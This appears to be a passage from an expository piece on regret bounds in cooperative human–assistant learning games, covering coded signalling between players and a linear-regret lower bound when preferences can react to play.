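The human also has to follow an algorithm that plans for both players, and carry out the human's part of the plan. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so it has to learn its own part from the rewards, and learn again every time the plan changes. An assistant that adapts to p different plans has regret of about √(pT). The plan changes about √T times, so the regret is about T^(3/4).

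The rate improves to about √T if the two players agree on a code before the game starts. When the plan changes, the human announces the change and spells out the assistant's new policy through a series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. But during the announcement, the human chooses actions to convey the message, regardless of their effects. The proof allows for the maximum loss in each of these rounds, which could be a catastrophe.

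All these guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If preferences can depend on what the players did earlier, regret can be linear. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with a game in which the assistant must guess the human's preference, and the human has one fewer signal than there are preferences.

With three preferences and two signals, the best fixed pair of policies ignores the rarest preference and guesses correctly at least 2/3 of the time. In each round, each signal can lead to only one preference being guessed with probability above 1/2, so at least one of the three is guessed correctly with probability at most 1/2. An opponent who knows how the players choose their policies can pick that preference every round and keep their success rate at or below 1/2. Regret against the full reward of the best pair is then at least (2/3 − 1/2)T = T/6.

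This doesn't contradict the 63% guarantee, since 63% of 2/3 is less than 1/2. With five preferences and four signals, however, the best pair succeeds at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is just over 1/2, so even the weaker kind of regret is linear.

Fixing the preferences in advance rules out such an opponent. It also rules out a human whose wishes change in response to the assistant, although ordinary changes of mind would probably do less damage than an opponent who always picks the worst case.

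The assistant also observes the true reward after every round, including rounds where it misunderstood the human. The model in the second plant received no such correction after its training stopped.
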